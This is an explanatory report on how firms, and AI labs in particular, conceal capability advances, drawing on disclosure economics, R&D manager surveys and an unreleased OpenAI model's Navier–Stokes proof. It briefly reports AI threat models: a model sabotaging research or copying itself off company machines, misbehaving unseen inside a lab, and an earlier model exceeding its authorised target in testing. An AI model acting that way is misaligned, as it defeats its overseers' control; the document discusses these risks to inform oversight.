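# When firms conceal capability advances, and what that means for AI warning signs

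## What it means to conceal an advance, and why warnings depend on disclosure

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) described the model as "not yet released to the public". Mathematicians could read and check the proof but could not use the model that wrote it.

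OpenAI is a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The proof was evidence of a capability advance, which is a new ability to make or do something, as distinct from the method used to do it. Many plans for managing AI risks assume that the public will see such advances as they happen. Governments, researchers and other companies watch test scores, product releases and scientific results, and they tighten rules or prepare defences when something dangerous looks near. This works only to the extent that labs disclose their advances. OpenAI chose to announce its result, but it could have kept it secret.

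### What a firm can hide, and how

A firm with a new capability can hide that the advance exists, how good it is, how it works, or what the firm uses it for. It can easily disclose some of these and hide others. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its own engineers. Outsiders know that the tool exists and what it is for, but they cannot test how good it is.

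Of the items on that list, rivals mostly want the method, while people watching for danger mostly want to know what a model can do and what its owner is doing with it. A lab that guards its method but publishes honest measurements of its models has therefore withheld little that those watching for danger need. From here on, secrecy means deliberately keeping outsiders from knowing that an advance exists, how it works, or both.

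Firms can also hide things in several ways:

- **Lying** means making a false statement, such as denying that a model can do something the lab has watched it do. A single document or former employee can expose it.
- **Silence** leaves nothing to contradict. Outsiders who hear nothing cannot tell a lab with no advance from a lab that is keeping one quiet.
- **Delay** means disclosing later than the firm could have. The harm depends on what outsiders would have done with the time.
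- **Selective disclosure** means revealing some results and holding back others according to what they show. Every published statement can be true while the overall picture is wrong.

When firms disclose results selectively, they usually leave out the number of attempts. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the Navier–Stokes model in October 2026, it also stated that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. From the manuscripts alone, readers could not have told how often the model succeeds.

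Some secrecy is responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares it to the responsible disclosure of software flaws, which does not mean announcing a flaw the day it is found. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR acknowledges that openness sometimes reduces security and that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against thieves. METR asks labs for less than full openness. It wants them to publish the policies by which they decide whether to build larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities and limit the risks of internal use. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public can trust that labs follow those policies.

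### The chain from capability to warning

Several things have to happen after a model gains an ability before anyone outside the lab acts on it. The table lists them in their usual order, though a lab may announce an ability before using it, and the public sometimes finds abilities the lab missed.

| Stage | How a lab can conceal | How delay arises with no intent to hide |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | It cannot: nobody knows yet | Nobody has set the task, or spent enough computing on it |
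| The lab finds out | Avoid tests whose results would oblige it to act | Tests take time, and staff may not expect success |
| The lab uses the model | Confine the use to a few staff and say nothing | Outsiders have no view of ordinary work inside a company |
| The lab announces the ability | Stay silent, wait, or publish only some results | Staff check the result and write it up |
| The public gets access | Keep the model, or its strongest version, in-house | Safety tests and staged releases |
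| Outsiders measure the ability | Refuse access to testers, or limit what they may publish | Existing tests are too easy, and new ones take time to build |

The internal-public lag is the time between a lab having a capability and outsiders learning that it exists. It normally runs from the top row of the table to the announcement, although a leak can cut it short. Part of the lag exists because the lab itself does not yet know what its model can do. The Navier–Stokes model had been in training since late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), and OpenAI tried it on the prize problems on 1 September only after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said. The attempt used as many as 10,000 copies of the model at once, and a smaller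 trial might have found nothing, so it is hard to name the day on which the lab "had" the capability.

Checking a result also delays its disclosure. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's timeline, in which the proof came on 5 September after about 88 hours and computer verification took another 17. The lag in this case was therefore a matter of days, or about two weeks if counted from the training. An earlier result, on a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, took about two weeks from first attempt to news, going by Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Outside mathematicians checked that proof before OpenAI published it.

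A company can announce an advance soon after achieving it, yet outsiders may wait a long time before they can examine the model behind it. On 6 October, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* still described the company as "working to responsibly release" the model.

The order of events matters most for safety in the third row of the table. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. METR lists three dangers that begin during internal deployment or earlier: thieves may steal the model, employees may secretly misuse it for their own ends, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging further research or copying itself off the company's machines. This last danger could arise even during training. Tests that a lab runs just before public release,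 and any warnings that depend on the release, come too late for all three.

An outsider who sees a model held back for months usually cannot tell why. A commentary in AI Frontiers gives two explanations. Labs spend months testing and refining a model before release, which the commentary supports. But once models can do the work of software engineers and researchers, a lab also gains by keeping the best ones for itself, since selling access would give competitors the same help. The commentary adds that society could use the delay as an "adaptation buffer", with security firms using the new model to find and patch flaws before attackers have anything similar. This would only work if the lab told at least those defenders about the model.

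Even full access does not guarantee that an advance can be measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's leading public model at the time of the Navier–Stokes proof, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI considered its internal model significantly better at mathematics than Astra, but the test could hardly have shown the difference with only two percentage points left to gain.

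### Warning signs and the fire-alarm dispute

A public milestone is an event, such as a benchmark score, a release or a solved problem, that outsiders use to judge progress. A warning sign is an observation that people have agreed, or expect, will lead to preparation or action before a danger arrives. A milestone becomes a warning sign only when someone has planned a response to it or can count on one.

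Proposed warning signs for AI are mostly of four kinds, and labs have much more control over some than others. To verify that a model has passed a benchmark threshold, outsiders need access to it or must take the lab's word. They don't need access to verify a solved problem, since anyone competent can check a proof, but the lab chooses when to announce it. Accidents are harder to conceal if they harm people outside the company, while a model's misbehavior inside the lab may leave no public trace.

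The fourth sort, the automation of AI research, takes place almost entirely inside the lab. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Erdős result in May, it wrote that AI was about to take a serious role in creative research, "most importantly AI research itself". Labs report some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied a November release, has sections on internal deployment and AI self-improvement. But the internal-deployment section covers the two models OpenAI was then releasing, so it appeared when the public was getting them too.

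Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no public event could serve as an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley put groups of three students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and let smoke in. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment.

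He argued that progress in AI will only ever produce ambiguous signs. Each impressive feat could mean that AI has come a long way, or that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the second explanation was largely right. People can't rely on experts to settle the matter either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

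Secrecy matters in Yudkowsky's argument because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, which he calls peak knowledge, while nearly everyone forecasting it has only average knowledge. When Fermi's reactor was already running at the University of Chicago, most physicists would still have called such a thing remote, and most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant probability that AGI would arrive the same way, with little sign of it outside the project that builds it. He advised starting safety work at once, because people who wait for a clear signal will still be waiting when it is too late to help.

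One reader of the essay objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. On that view, even a somewhat arbitrary milestone could work as a warning if governments and companies had rehearsed their response to it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) offers a less arbitrary way to choose milestones. Its warning signs are named after the canaries that miners took underground to detect bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to an event of concern, map which depend on which, and pick out those that underpin many others. One candidate is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and use it in new settings. On the experts' map, it is a likely requirement for continual learning, reinterpreting old data, and planning when rewards come late.

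The two sides want different things from a warning sign. Yudkowsky wants one that would convince everybody that AGI is close. He doubts that such a sign exists, and past experience supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a short explainer, notes that people once proposed feats such as winning at chess or Go as the sign, and that AI achieved them without causing general alarm. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to those feats, so they are weak evidence about how a threshold with a rehearsed response would work. Cremer and Whittlestone want only enough notice for experts and citizens to debate a development while they can still influence it. They call their method a prototype that others have yet to test, and they concede that it assumes some time between one milestone and the next.

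When a lab delays disclosing an advance, the public has less time to respond to it. If experts choose a milestone as a warning sign and a lab passes it without telling anyone, the public gets no warning, however well the experts chose.

### Hiding bad results and hiding good ones

Firms that hide failures and firms that hide advances have nearly opposite motives, so evidence that firms do one is weak evidence that they do the other. A drug company that hides a failed trial wants doctors to keep prescribing its product, and it would only lose by publishing. An AI lab that keeps quiet about a model that speeds up its own research gives up praise, investment and recruits to stay ahead of its rivals, and it may change its mind as soon as one catches up.

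A single AI result can be both good and bad news. The Astra announcement advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. An investor may see a product ahead of its competitors, while a regulator sees a model that might help criminals break into computers. The same page reports that an earlier model, tested without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new evaluation, while Astra did so in 0% of cases. OpenAI built that evaluation recently, so the timing doesn't suggest earlier concealment. Still, OpenAI presented the earlier model's unflattering result in a comparison that made the new product look good.

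Outsiders will be less worried than they should be if a lab hides good results, which makes its models look weaker than they are, or bad results, which makes them look safer. But labs also want to impress investors and customers, which encourages them to make early and generous claims. Reasoning about motives cannot settle whether the incentive to hide results or to promote them is stronger, and the available evidence is of several kinds, each with different gaps.

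Economic theory can identify the conditions under which firms benefit from silence, but not how often firms meet them. Surveys show how R&D managers in many industries rate secrecy against patents and other protections, though these ratings are self-reported. Patents and publications record what firms did, but include only what they chose to file or print. Audits of clinical trials can detect missing results, because registries and regulators list trials that companies started, and an auditor can count those whose results never appeared. These audits mostly measure the hiding of bad news. Histories of technical advances kept secret for years provide evidence about the hiding of good news and how long a secret can last, but they cover only secrets that eventually came out. The record of the frontier labs' conduct is the most directly relevant to AI, but it is also the shortest, and the labs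 wrote much of it themselves.

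## What economic theory predicts about disclosure

Around 1980, economists began to model how a firm decides whether to disclose something it has learned about itself and can prove. They had in mind sellers of goods and managers of listed companies. They first concluded that a firm cannot gain by staying silent, and much of the later theory is about exceptions to that result.

### Why silence can give a firm away

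*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a monopolist can mislead buyers by saying nothing. Its example is a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with, say, three apples could have written "at least three" and got a better price. Buyers likewise take a label that reads "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

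The same logic applies to a whole industry. Suppose each firm has an advance worth between 0 and 100 to investors, with every value equally likely. If all firms stay silent, investors value each advance at the average, 50, so every firm with an advance worth more than 50 gains by disclosing it. Investors then know that the remaining advances are worth less than 50 and value them at 25. Firms with advances worth between 25 and 50 now disclose too, which lowers the valuation of those still silent to 12.5. Economists call this process unravelling. It continues until investors assume that a silent firm's advance is worth nothing, so a manager who foresees this outcome discloses at once.

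In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) got the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman conceals is bad, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If firms behaved like this, public milestones would be reliable, since any lab with an advance would announce it. A duty to disclose would also add nothing to a law against lying.

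The argument needs several assumptions:

- Firms tell the truth, and outsiders can check what they say. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to verify.
- Disclosure is free, both in the telling and in its consequences.
- Outsiders know that the firm has the information.
- Outsiders notice silence and assume the worst.
- The firm wants to look as good as possible to the people it is trying to persuade.

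Sellers can sometimes get round the first assumption. Grossman showed that a manufacturer who cannot prove that a car is well built can instead offer to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will distrust a manufacturer who offers less than full cover.

Milgrom acknowledged that his model makes an extreme assumption about what buyers can verify. They can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers could do. He also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then presents the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. The buyer is not fooled, but learns little about what was left out. A reader of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts could likewise have suspected that weaker results were missing without knowing how many.

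### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Disclosure can carry costs such as proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses because rivals or others learn from what it discloses. Smith's Stanford University teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out a simplified version of Verrecchia's model. Investors know that the firm has a result, and the firm discloses it if the gain in its valuation covers the cost.

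Keep the advances worth 0 to 100, and let disclosure cost 20. Somewhere there is a cutoff, t, at which a firm is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, it gets t − 20. If it stays silent, investors cannot distinguish it from the other silent firms, whose advances run from 0 to t, so they value it at the average, t/2. The cutoff therefore solves

t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40.

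Firms with advances worth more than 40 disclose them, and firms with advances worth less do not. Investors value a silent firm at 20, which is correct on average, but they cannot tell a firm with an advance worth 39 from a firm with nothing. A higher cost keeps more firms silent. The cutoff in this example is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 even the firm with the best possible advance gains nothing by announcing it. Smith gives the general condition for other distributions: disclosure stops when the cost is at least the gap between the best possible value and the average.

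The cost of disclosure is unlikely to be fixed, because a greater advance usually gives rivals more to learn. If it were fixed, firms would conceal only their weaker results. That would reassure anyone watching for dangerous advances, since the greatest ones would be the most certain to come out. Smith notes that the early work is often criticized for assuming a fixed cost. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) responded with a model in which disclosure costs more when the firm has more private information.

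With the same numbers, suppose instead that disclosure costs a firm a share k of what its advance is worth. A firm at the cutoff t then keeps (1 − k)t if it discloses and still gets t/2 if it stays silent. When k is under one half, disclosing is better at every cutoff, so silence unravels and all firms disclose. If k is over one half, firms at any cutoff do better by staying silent, so the cutoff climbs to 100 and no firm discloses. If k is 60%, for instance, even the firm with the greatest advance would keep only 40 by announcing it, while investors would value the firm at 50 if it said nothing.

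Full disclosure could also persist when k is over one half, if investors took any silence as proof of a worthless advance. But it would be fragile, because if a few of the weakest firms went quiet, slightly stronger ones would do better by joining them, then stronger ones still. All the firms would also be better off if none of them disclosed. The figure of one half depends on all values being equally likely. Because the change is abrupt, an open industry could go silent if rivals began to learn slightly more from announcements, even if firms were no less honest than before.

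Firms may also disclose only their middling results. According to Smith, Alfred Wagenhofer found equilibria of this kind in 1990, in a model where good news makes an outside party more likely to harm the firm. Suppose disclosure is free for advances worth up to 80, but above 80 it provokes a reaction, perhaps from a regulator or a larger rival, that costs the firm more than the advance is worth. Firms above 80 then never disclose. Because a silent firm might be one of these, outsiders value silent firms at about 43, so firms below 43 stay silent too. Outsiders see only moderate advances and cannot tell whether a silent firm has nothing or has the most important advance in the industry.

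All these examples assume that managers want a high valuation today. Verrecchia (2001) called this "the thorniest problem with the early work" in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field. In the example with a cost of 20, 60% of firms pay to disclose, which reduces the average firm's value from 50 to 38. Shareholders who did not yet know their firm's result would therefore be better off forbidding the manager from ever disclosing. Verrecchia thought managers might still care about today's price, for example because the firm plans to sell new shares or use its shares to buy another company. A firm with no such plans can keep quiet and let the advance show up in its profits.

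The cost of disclosing some information can also lead a firm to withhold harmless information. The survey mentions Ronald Dye's work on firms that have both costly and costless information to disclose, where one kind may hint at the other. For example, a lab might hold back a test score if the pattern of results would help rivals guess its method.

### When outsiders do not know if there is anything to report

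Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered news that would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings, such as a manager's forecast of annual profits. Disclosing such news does not help rivals, so unravelling should occur, yet managers were reluctant to disclose. His explanation was that investors may not know whether the manager has any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

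Suppose that one firm in four has no result to report, and that disclosure is free. Investors would value a firm at the average, 50, if they knew it had no result. The other firms disclose only if their result would earn them a higher valuation than silence, which makes the cutoff about 33 on the 100-point scale. Half of the silent firms then have nothing to report, and half are hiding results that average about 17. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent firm at about 33, which is more than the firms hiding results would get by disclosing them.

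The cutoff in this model is always below the average, so firms hide only poor results. How many they hide depends on how sure outsiders are that the firm has a result. If only one firm in sixteen has nothing to report, the cutoff falls to 20, and if outsiders know that every firm has a result, every firm discloses it. A public register that lists the experiments firms have started, but not the results, can therefore force firms to disclose those results. Smith suggests that the model suits drug companies, because a patent protects them from rivals whatever they disclose, and outsiders do not know when trial results will arrive.

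Dye's model can apply to hidden advances because an advance that pleases investors can be bad news to a regulator. If a lab finds that its model could help someone build a weapon, it can say nothing, and a regulator that does not know which tests the lab has run cannot distinguish that lab from one that never ran the test.

The models of Verrecchia and Dye do not explain well why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that models of voluntary disclosure could not account for how often companies issue gloomy forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, fear lawsuits if they wait, or hope to discourage competitors. The models leave out these motives because they assume a manager who cares only about today's share price, so they probably exaggerate how much bad news firms hide.

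### How rivals react

The proprietary cost in these examples is a fixed number, but in reality it depends on what rivals do with the news. Darrough (1993) pointed out that informing competitors sometimes raises a firm's profits, depending on how the firms compete and what kind of information they have. Smith distinguishes between news about the firm itself and news about the whole market. A firm that has cut its costs may want rivals to know, because they may produce less in response. If it has discovered that demand is unexpectedly strong, it would rather not tell them, because they would produce more.

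Announcing an AI advance shows rivals that they are behind, which may discourage them, but it also shows that the advance is possible, which may tell them where to spend their money. In a 2008 model by David Gill, the leader in a patent race discloses its progress to persuade its competitor to give up. It is doubtful that this would work on a well-funded rival, which might try harder instead.

The threat of new competitors also affects disclosure. Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton (1990) modelled a firm that wants to impress investors without attracting an entrant to its market. If entry is cheap or the market already looks promising, the entrant will probably come anyway, so the firm loses little by disclosing and does so. If entry is expensive or the market looks poor, an announcement could persuade the entrant to come in, so the firm may stay silent. By that logic, firms should be most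 secretive about a technology before outsiders believe in it, and less so once competitors have committed to it.

### Raising money without teaching competitors

*Innovation and Communication* (1983), by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter, models firms racing to make an invention. Each has private technical knowledge, and better knowledge gives it a better chance of winning. A firm needs outside finance, and it gets better terms if investors believe its knowledge is good. Claims alone will not convince them, so the firm can prove its quality only by disclosing part of what it knows. Rivals see the disclosure too, which improves their chances of winning.

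The firm therefore discloses until the harm to its position in the race from revealing a little more would equal the gain from cheaper finance. Investors can infer the quality of all the firm's knowledge from the part it discloses, because a firm with little in reserve would lose too much by revealing the same amount. This result holds only if the firm needs outside money, its knowledge can be divided into parts, and rivals learn whatever investors learn. A firm with enough cash has no reason to disclose anything.

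Firms can often inform investors while revealing little to rivals. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) begins with a company that shows potential shareholders "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". A demonstration can prove what a technology does while revealing very little about how it works, and a public one would also inform people watching for danger. But the company could instead give the demonstration in a private meeting under a confidentiality agreement. AI labs' considerable need for money would then produce no public information.

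Some theory also covers private deals. *Protecting Innovation Through Patents and Trade Secrets*, a review of research on how firms protect inventions, describes Sudipto Bhattacharya and Sergei Guriev's 2006 model of the sale of unfinished technical knowledge. The parties can patent the knowledge and sell it openly, or make a closed deal that rules out further disclosure. They choose the closed deal when the knowledge is valuable enough and the risk of leaks is high enough.

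### Patents for small inventions, secrecy for large ones

A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude imitators for a limited period. In return, the inventor must explain the invention in a document that specialists can understand. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014) note in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* that firms may keep their most valuable inventions secret even when they could patent them.

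In *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), James Anton and Dennis Yao model an innovator that has found a cheaper way to make something and a rival that is less able to innovate and does not know how much cheaper the new method is. Disclosing more can convince the rival that it faces a strong competitor and should produce less, but it also makes copying easier. A patent gives only limited protection, because a rival that copies might not have to pay damages.

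The innovator's choice depends on the size of the invention. If it is small, the rival has little to gain from copying and the risk of damages deters it, so the innovator patents and discloses. If it is medium-sized, the rival copies, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee. If it is large, the rival would gain more from full disclosure than the innovator could hope to recover in court, so the innovator relies mainly on secrecy.

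This result depends on patents being weak, on disclosure substantially helping imitators, and on the rival being less capable. *Protecting Innovation Through Patents and Trade Secrets* contrasts it with a 2011 model by Malte Mosel in which the rival is equally capable. In that model, the innovator patents its major inventions but not its small ones, which aren't worth the filing fees. Other models in the same review share the conclusion that a firm should patent an invention if competitors are likely to make it soon, and keep it secret if the firm has a long lead that it expects to maintain. Secrecy is then most attractive when the leading firm knows much more than everyone else, which is a problem for anyone who relies on public signs of progress.

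However, Anton and Yao's big secrets are mainly about method. The innovator in their model may be willing to let its rival know that its costs are low, as long as the rival cannot find out how it lowered them. An AI lab could likewise publish what its system can do and keep its training methods secret. Anton and Yao's model gives the lab a reason to conceal the capability too only if rivals could learn something useful from knowing about it.

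### Predictions to test

Verrecchia's survey found no central theory of disclosure, only a collection of stylised models that each deal with a small piece of the problem. But some predictions follow from several of them and do not depend on the details of any one. Managers' own reasons for secrecy and the records of what firms disclosed can both be used to test them. Other things being equal, secrecy should be more common when:

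- The advance is easy to copy once someone has explained it. If rivals could work it out anyway by taking the product apart, silence protects little and a patent is more attractive.
- The advance is hard to observe from outside. People who do not know whether a firm has anything to disclose cannot read much into its silence.
- The firm uses the advance internally. A process innovation, meaning a better way of producing something that the firm uses itself and does not sell, gives rivals no product to examine. The firm can also profit from it without having to convince any customers.

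Secrecy should be less common when:

- The firm needs outside money soon and cannot persuade investors in private. This applies to announcements more than to patents, which are expensive enough that firms short of cash tend to prefer secrecy to patenting.
- The firm needs customers, who will pay more for a product if they can check its quality.
- The firm needs staff. The models deal with buyers and investors, but a researcher choosing between employers has the same reason to be suspicious of one that has nothing to show.

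## What R&D managers say about secrecy

Since the early 1980s, economists have surveyed R&D managers about appropriability mechanisms, which are ways of keeping the profit from an innovation, such as patents, secrecy or being first to market. In most of these surveys, managers rate secrecy above patents. But the economists did not ask whether outsiders knew that an innovation existed, so the surveys are better evidence that firms guard their methods than that firms conceal what they can do.

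### Two surveys of American manufacturers

A Yale-led team ran the first of these surveys in 1983. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the answers of 650 R&D managers at publicly traded companies in 130 lines of business. The managers rated how well each mechanism protected the competitive advantages of new or improved products, and separately of new or improved processes, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They described what was typical in their industry, so they did not have to reveal their own company's practices.

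The second survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, used a less subjective scale. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, sampled 3,240 labs at manufacturing firms, received 1,478 responses and analysed 1,165, leaving out the smallest firms. Managers reported the percentage of innovations in the previous three years for which each mechanism had been effective in protecting the firm's "competitive advantage from those innovations", choosing one of five bands, such as 10% to 40%. The researchers then averaged the midpoints.

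| Mechanism | Products, 1983 (scale of 1 to 7) | Processes, 1983 (scale of 1 to 7) | Products, 1994 (share of innovations) | Processes, 1994 (share of innovations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Learning faster from production | 5.1 | 5.0 | Not asked | Not asked |
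| Manufacturing capabilities | Not asked | Not asked | 46% | 43% |

In 1983, managers rated secrecy as the least effective way to protect a product. For processes, they rated it above patents but below everything else. By 1994, secrecy was level at the top for products with lead time, the advantage a firm has from being ahead of its rivals, and was clearly first for processes. Patents ranked second to last for both products and processes, above only a catch-all category of other legal protections.

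In 1994, secrecy scored the same for products and processes. It led for processes only because the other mechanisms scored lower there. Managers may have had fewer other ways to profit from processes, and the figures don't show that they found processes easier to keep secret.

The 1994 percentages add up to well over 100% because firms often protect one innovation in several ways. A firm may keep a product secret until launch, then patent it and try to stay ahead of imitators. Chemical companies sometimes patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret. Secrecy can also support lead time, since a lead probably lasts longer if rivals cannot find out how the firm got it. In the Yale answers on processes, high ratings for secrecy tended to go with high ratings for lead time.

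Industries varied widely around these averages. Secrecy was effective for 76% of process innovations in a miscellaneous group of chemical industries but for only 20% in printing and publishing. In the drug industry, it was effective for 68% of process innovations and 54% of product innovations. Computer makers relied more on lead time, or being first, which protected 61% of their product innovations, compared with 44% for secrecy.

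### Whether firms became more secretive

The two surveys' scores are on different scales, so Cohen and colleagues compared rankings. Because the Yale sample was mostly large firms, they dropped firms with annual sales under $500 million. They then matched 33 industries with at least four responses in each survey. The table shows in how many of those industries each mechanism ranked first or second.

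| Mechanism | Products, 1983 | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1983 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| Patents | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Lead time | 28 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| Sales and service | 32 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Manufacturing capabilities | Not asked | 6 | Not asked | 22 |

Cohen and colleagues did not know why secrecy had risen so much. They suggested that technological competition had grown since 1980, and that a firm can increase secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can build a lead or a sales force. A communications equipment manufacturer told them, "One advantage of secrecy is it is cheap."

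Some of the change may come from differences between the questionnaires. For products, sales and service fell from 32 industries to 8, and it is hard to believe they became so much less important in eleven years. A manager could rate good service as very effective in general, a 6 on the Yale scale, yet name it for only a minority of particular innovations. For processes, manufacturing capabilities ranked first or second in 22 industries in 1994, but the Yale survey did not offer that option.

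But other evidence suggests that at least part of the rise was real. In a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey of 236 firms, which used a scale much like Yale's, secrecy ranked just behind lead time and well ahead of patents. Firms had also grown more worried since 1983 about how much a patent discloses. Cohen and colleagues also cite Josh Lerner's finding that trade secret disputes made up 43% of intellectual property cases in a sample of 530 firms, although a single figure cannot show a trend. Secrecy probably became more important to American manufacturers between the two surveys, but by less than the jump from 0 to 24 industries suggests.

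### Why firms avoid patents and keep processes secret

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, managers gave one or more reasons for their most recent decision not to patent an invention. The most common, at 65%, was that rivals could legally invent around the patent, which means getting the same result by a slightly different method. Next came the difficulty of proving that the invention was new (55%) and the amount of information a patent discloses (47%). On disclosure, one chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" When managers had to choose the most important reason, 32% chose the difficulty of proving novelty, 25% inventing around and 24% disclosure.

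The 24% is the share of managers, each thinking of one recent invention, not the share of inventions that firms keep secret to avoid disclosure. It may also understate concern about disclosure. A rival can invent around a patent more easily after reading it, so some managers who gave inventing around as their main reason were probably worried about disclosure too.

In the Yale survey, managers rated disclosure as a greater limit on what patents can do for processes (4.2) than for products (3.7). Competitors can buy a product and take it apart, while a process can stay inside the factory, where few outsiders see it. Managers rated reverse engineering 4.8 as a way to learn about rivals' products and 4.1 as a way to learn about their processes.

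Patents also protect processes less well. A firm that patents a production method publishes instructions that a competitor could follow in secret, and the firm may never find out. One chemical company researcher told Cohen and colleagues that his firm thinks twice about patenting a process if infringement would be "difficult to police". Searle (2021) notes in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for the UK government, that some processes can't be patented at all, particularly new ways of marketing or of organising work.

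Firms also have less reason to talk about a new process than a new product. Levin and colleagues observed that a company has every incentive to advertise a new product's advantages and get it into customers' hands, but no such incentive with a cheaper production method. This fits the theoretical prediction about process innovations.

Secrecy did not usually keep a method from rivals for long. In 106 of 129 industries, the median manager in the Yale survey thought a competitor could duplicate a major unpatented process within three years, and in 74 of them the median manager thought a competitor could duplicate a typical one within a year. Managers considered independent research the best way to learn about a rival's process, ahead of licensing it, hiring the rival's researchers or reading its patents. The survey's time estimates are for duplicating an innovation, and an outsider could learn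 that it exists much sooner or much later.

### Evidence from Europe, Japan and newer American surveys

European firms answered much as American ones did. Anthony Arundel's 2001 study found that in the early 1990s they rated secrecy as more effective than patents. Searle reports that 70% of UK firms that develop new products and processes protect them with trade secrets. International trade law defines a trade secret as secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Larger UK firms rely on trade secrets more than smaller ones, and firms with patents tend to keep a larger proportion of their innovations secret than firms without them.

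Japanese managers gave the opposite answer when researchers asked them identical questions at about the time of the 1994 survey. They rated secrecy as the least effective of the major mechanisms and patents among the most effective. Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that the wording of their questions did not push people towards secrecy, and thought that culture or other national differences might explain the gap. Given this result, Chinese AI labs, for example, might also answer differently from American manufacturers.

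The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys covered only manufacturing and mainly reached large firms. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used a much broader US Census survey of firms with at least five employees, covering 2008 to 2015. Firms rated how important several types of intellectual property protection had been to them in the past year. Under 2% of firms had patented anything in a five-year period, but these firms did over 90% of American R&D. Firms rated trade secrets as more important than patents. Larger firms rated every type of protection as more important than smaller firms did, while a firm's age made no clear difference.

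Most companies have little technology to protect. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type* reports that in 2018, 81% of all American companies considered trade secrets not at all important, and 91% said the same of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers inventions. Companies that do R&D are a better comparison for AI labs. The center's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* reports that in 2022, 46% of these companies considered trade secrets very important, and 28% said the same of utility patents.

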